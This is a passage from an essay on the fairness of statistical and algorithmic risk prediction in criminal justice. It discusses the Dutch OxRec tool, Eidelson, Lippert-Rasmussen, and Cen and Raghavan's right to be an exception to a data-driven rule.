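Paying for admission greatly reduces a spectator's risk of losing in court if the evidence is a witness, but if it is the headcount, he loses either way and might as well climb in. Cohen's original figures are a borderline case, because if one of the 501 gatecrashers had paid, the probability would have been exactly 50% and the organisers would have lost.

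This argument counts against some of OxRec's inputs more than others. A man can't become older or undo an earlier conviction by obeying the law, but he can stop misusing drugs. The argument explains why punishing people on statistics would be bad policy, but it doesn't fully explain why the verdict seems unfair to the man himself. It also applies less clearly when the purpose is prevention. Many people accept quarantine for travellers from a place with an outbreak, although most are healthy and none can avoid quarantine by behaving well.

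### Respect for how people shape their lives

Quarantine, unlike a crime score, implies nothing about what the traveller will choose to do. The philosopher Benjamin Eidelson makes choice central in *Treating People as Individuals* (2013), and develops the view in *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015). He assumes that people are autonomous, meaning they shape their own lives partly through their choices. On his view, respecting people means taking this seriously when judging them, and he derives two requirements from it. We should give reasonable weight to whatever relevant evidence is reasonably available about how a person has used their autonomy. And if we predict their choices, we should not do it in a way that belittles their ability to choose for themselves.

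On this view, a prediction can be disrespectful even if it turns out to be right. Suppose a man's file shows that he finished drug treatment and has held a job for three years, but his probation officer judges him only by his age and neighbourhood. The officer has ignored how the man has chosen to live. Eidelson doesn't forbid statistics, and the officer could still consider the man's age while giving proper weight to the rest of the file.

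Eidelson's view fits the AI Act only in part. People don't choose where they are born, but they often choose how many children to have and what type of car to drive. A defender of the ban would have to say that these choices reveal too little about crime to be relevant. Eidelson's account is more convincing when officials ignore evidence about how a person has lived than when they have none, as in the gatecrasher case. There, the objection has to be that the court belittles the man's ability to choose by inferring his conduct from other people's. This isn't obvious, since we often predict what people will do without denying that it is up to them.

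Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), in *We Are All Different*, doubts that the right to be treated as an individual rules out as much as its defenders want. He suggests that treating somebody as an individual means using all the relevant information reasonably available, statistical or not. It can't mean avoiding generalisations if Schauer is correct that all evidence relies on them. On this view, statistical discrimination is compatible with the right as long as the decision-maker doesn't ignore other relevant evidence. People can also violate the right without using statistics, for example by rejecting an applicant on a whim.

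On this view, if nationality helps to predict a crime, a police force that leaves it out treats people less as individuals, because it uses less of the relevant information. Supporters of the ban therefore need another reason for leaving it out, such as the harm of making a minority live under suspicion.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Eidelson disagree about whether evidence of a person's own choices has a special status or is just more information. Suppose that birthplace and past convictions predicted crime equally well. On Lippert-Rasmussen's definition, both belong in the assessment. Eidelson can explain why many people would object to using birthplace but not past convictions. That counts in his favour, but neither account settles how certain a court must be before it locks someone up.

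### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that the more harm a decision could do, the more certain the decision-maker should be that the rule fits the person. Most learned rules are fitted to do well on average, so they fail for some people. Usually nobody can identify these people in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. They become exceptions through no fault of their own. A decision-maker therefore shouldn't presume that a rule fits a particular person, even if it is highly accurate overall. When a decision could do serious harm, the decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception until there is good enough reason to think otherwise.

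Copies of the same software also make the same mistakes, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup. If many employers use the same hiring program, they may all reject an applicant it underrates.

Cen and Raghavan propose to examine three things:

- **Harm.** How badly could the decision hurt this person?
- **Individualisation.** How much relevant information about this person does the rule take into account?
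- **Uncertainty.** How unsure is the prediction, and does the final decision reflect this?

They separate uncertainty into two parts. One comes from missing knowledge, which more data can reduce. The other is irreducible because the outcome depends on future events and choices. Their extreme example is a newborn whom the state would confine for life because a rule predicted that the child would one day commit murder. Even if the rule used everything knowable at birth, confinement would be unjustifiable because too much about the child's life remains open. This agrees with Eidelson's concern for agency but doesn't depend on it, since chance events would also leave the outcome open.

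Violating the right is different from making a wrong prediction. A judge who sentences people by tossing a coin violates it even when the result is correct, while a careful judge can make a wrong prediction without violating it. The distinction is useful because many errors are never discovered. If a court keeps someone in custody, nobody can check whether they would have offended if released.

The idea has precedents in sentencing. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected automatic death sentences and required courts to consider the individual offender's character and record. Cen and Raghavan want similar care in decisions made with software. They contrast this with the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man sentenced to six years in prison after the court consulted a risk score calculated by a secret method. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016,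 reasoning that using his gender made the tool more accurate and that he could have challenged the information about him. Cen and Raghavan object that accuracy over a group doesn't establish that the score suited Loomis, and that checking the tool would have placed an enormous burden on him.

Under the proposal, the decision-maker would have to justify the rule before using it. A person could still challenge a decision by showing that the decision-maker had neglected harm, individualisation or uncertainty. The decision-maker could defend the decision by showing that a different one would have cost too much or harmed others disproportionately, and the challenger could answer with a better procedure that avoids both problems.

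OxRec would probably have failed this examination. Its estimates could influence whether someone went to prison, so the potential harm was high. It used thirteen facts but gave officers nowhere to enter a psychosis they knew about. It gave a percentage, but the inspectorate found that officers didn't learn enough about the tool to recognise the people for whom it was less reliable. Two of the causes of exceptions that Cen and Raghavan describe were also present: the formula came from a different population, and relevant information was missing.

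The proposal doesn't say how certain a prediction must be to justify a given harm, which is the hardest judgement. It also focuses on harm to the person the decision is about. A robot that slows down for a pedestrian protects the person whose behaviour it is predicting, but a court that releases a dangerous man because the prediction is uncertain may expose someone else to harm. The right can still be useful, but courts would have to weigh it against the safety of possible victims. That would be hard even with a perfectly calibrated tool, because half of the people with a score of 50% would not reoffend.

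### Is more personal data a fair price?

OxRec provides several reasons to hesitate before collecting more information about individuals, which is an obvious remedy if the complaint is that profiles contain too little of it.

The probation service accepted a risk of discrimination by using the neighbourhood score, which by its own account changed the estimates by only 0 to 2 percentage points on average. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classifies both neighbourhood and income as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and the inspectorate concluded that using them without strict justification was unlawful. In answers to members of parliament in March 2026, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid acknowledged the inspectorate's concern about indirect discrimination, but added that such distinctions can be justified under strict conditions.

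It had rejected a similar trade-off over migration background, which was part of the original Swedish formula. The Dutch version gave everybody 30.75% of the points a migrant would have received, because migrants made up that share of the Swedish prisoners. This made the tool somewhat less individual, in Lippert-Rasmussen's sense, to avoid judging people by their origin. Retraining the formula without the variable would have been better, but giving up some information was reasonable.

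Better data may also harm the people they describe, even when the prediction is correct. If OxRec had included severe mental illness, it would have given people with psychosis higher scores, which might have led to treatment for some and prison for others. Including it would also have required medical information in a court file.

More detail can also weaken the evidence behind each prediction. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a medical program that compares a patient with similar earlier patients. The more narrowly the program defines "similar", the fewer matches it finds. OxRec's thirteen questions allow about 2.9 million combinations of answers, but its training data covered only 37,100 people, so at most 1.3% of the combinations can have occurred in the data. The formula handles the rest by assuming that each trait has the same proportional effect on everybody. That assumption is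 most likely to fail for people with unusual combinations, whom the extra detail was supposed to help.

Large amounts of data can also bring only small gains, as they did for the digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study. Crime might be easier to predict, but a police force would need evidence of this before collecting as much data. It would also have to collect the data from everyone, including the large majority who will never commit a serious crime, and nobody could decline as the volunteers in a vehicle test could.

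The loss of privacy is easier to justify when the police already have a reason to suspect somebody. In the Commission's robbery example, the police investigate two people because of what they have done, and everyone else keeps their privacy. People can also offer evidence about themselves, such as proof that they finished a treatment programme. But once most people with good records volunteer them, courts may start to hold it against others when they don't.

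Some improvements need no extra surveillance. The probation service could have corrected OxRec's swapped formulas without collecting more data. It could also have let officers record when they knew something important that the tool left out, and explain why they trusted its estimate less for that person.
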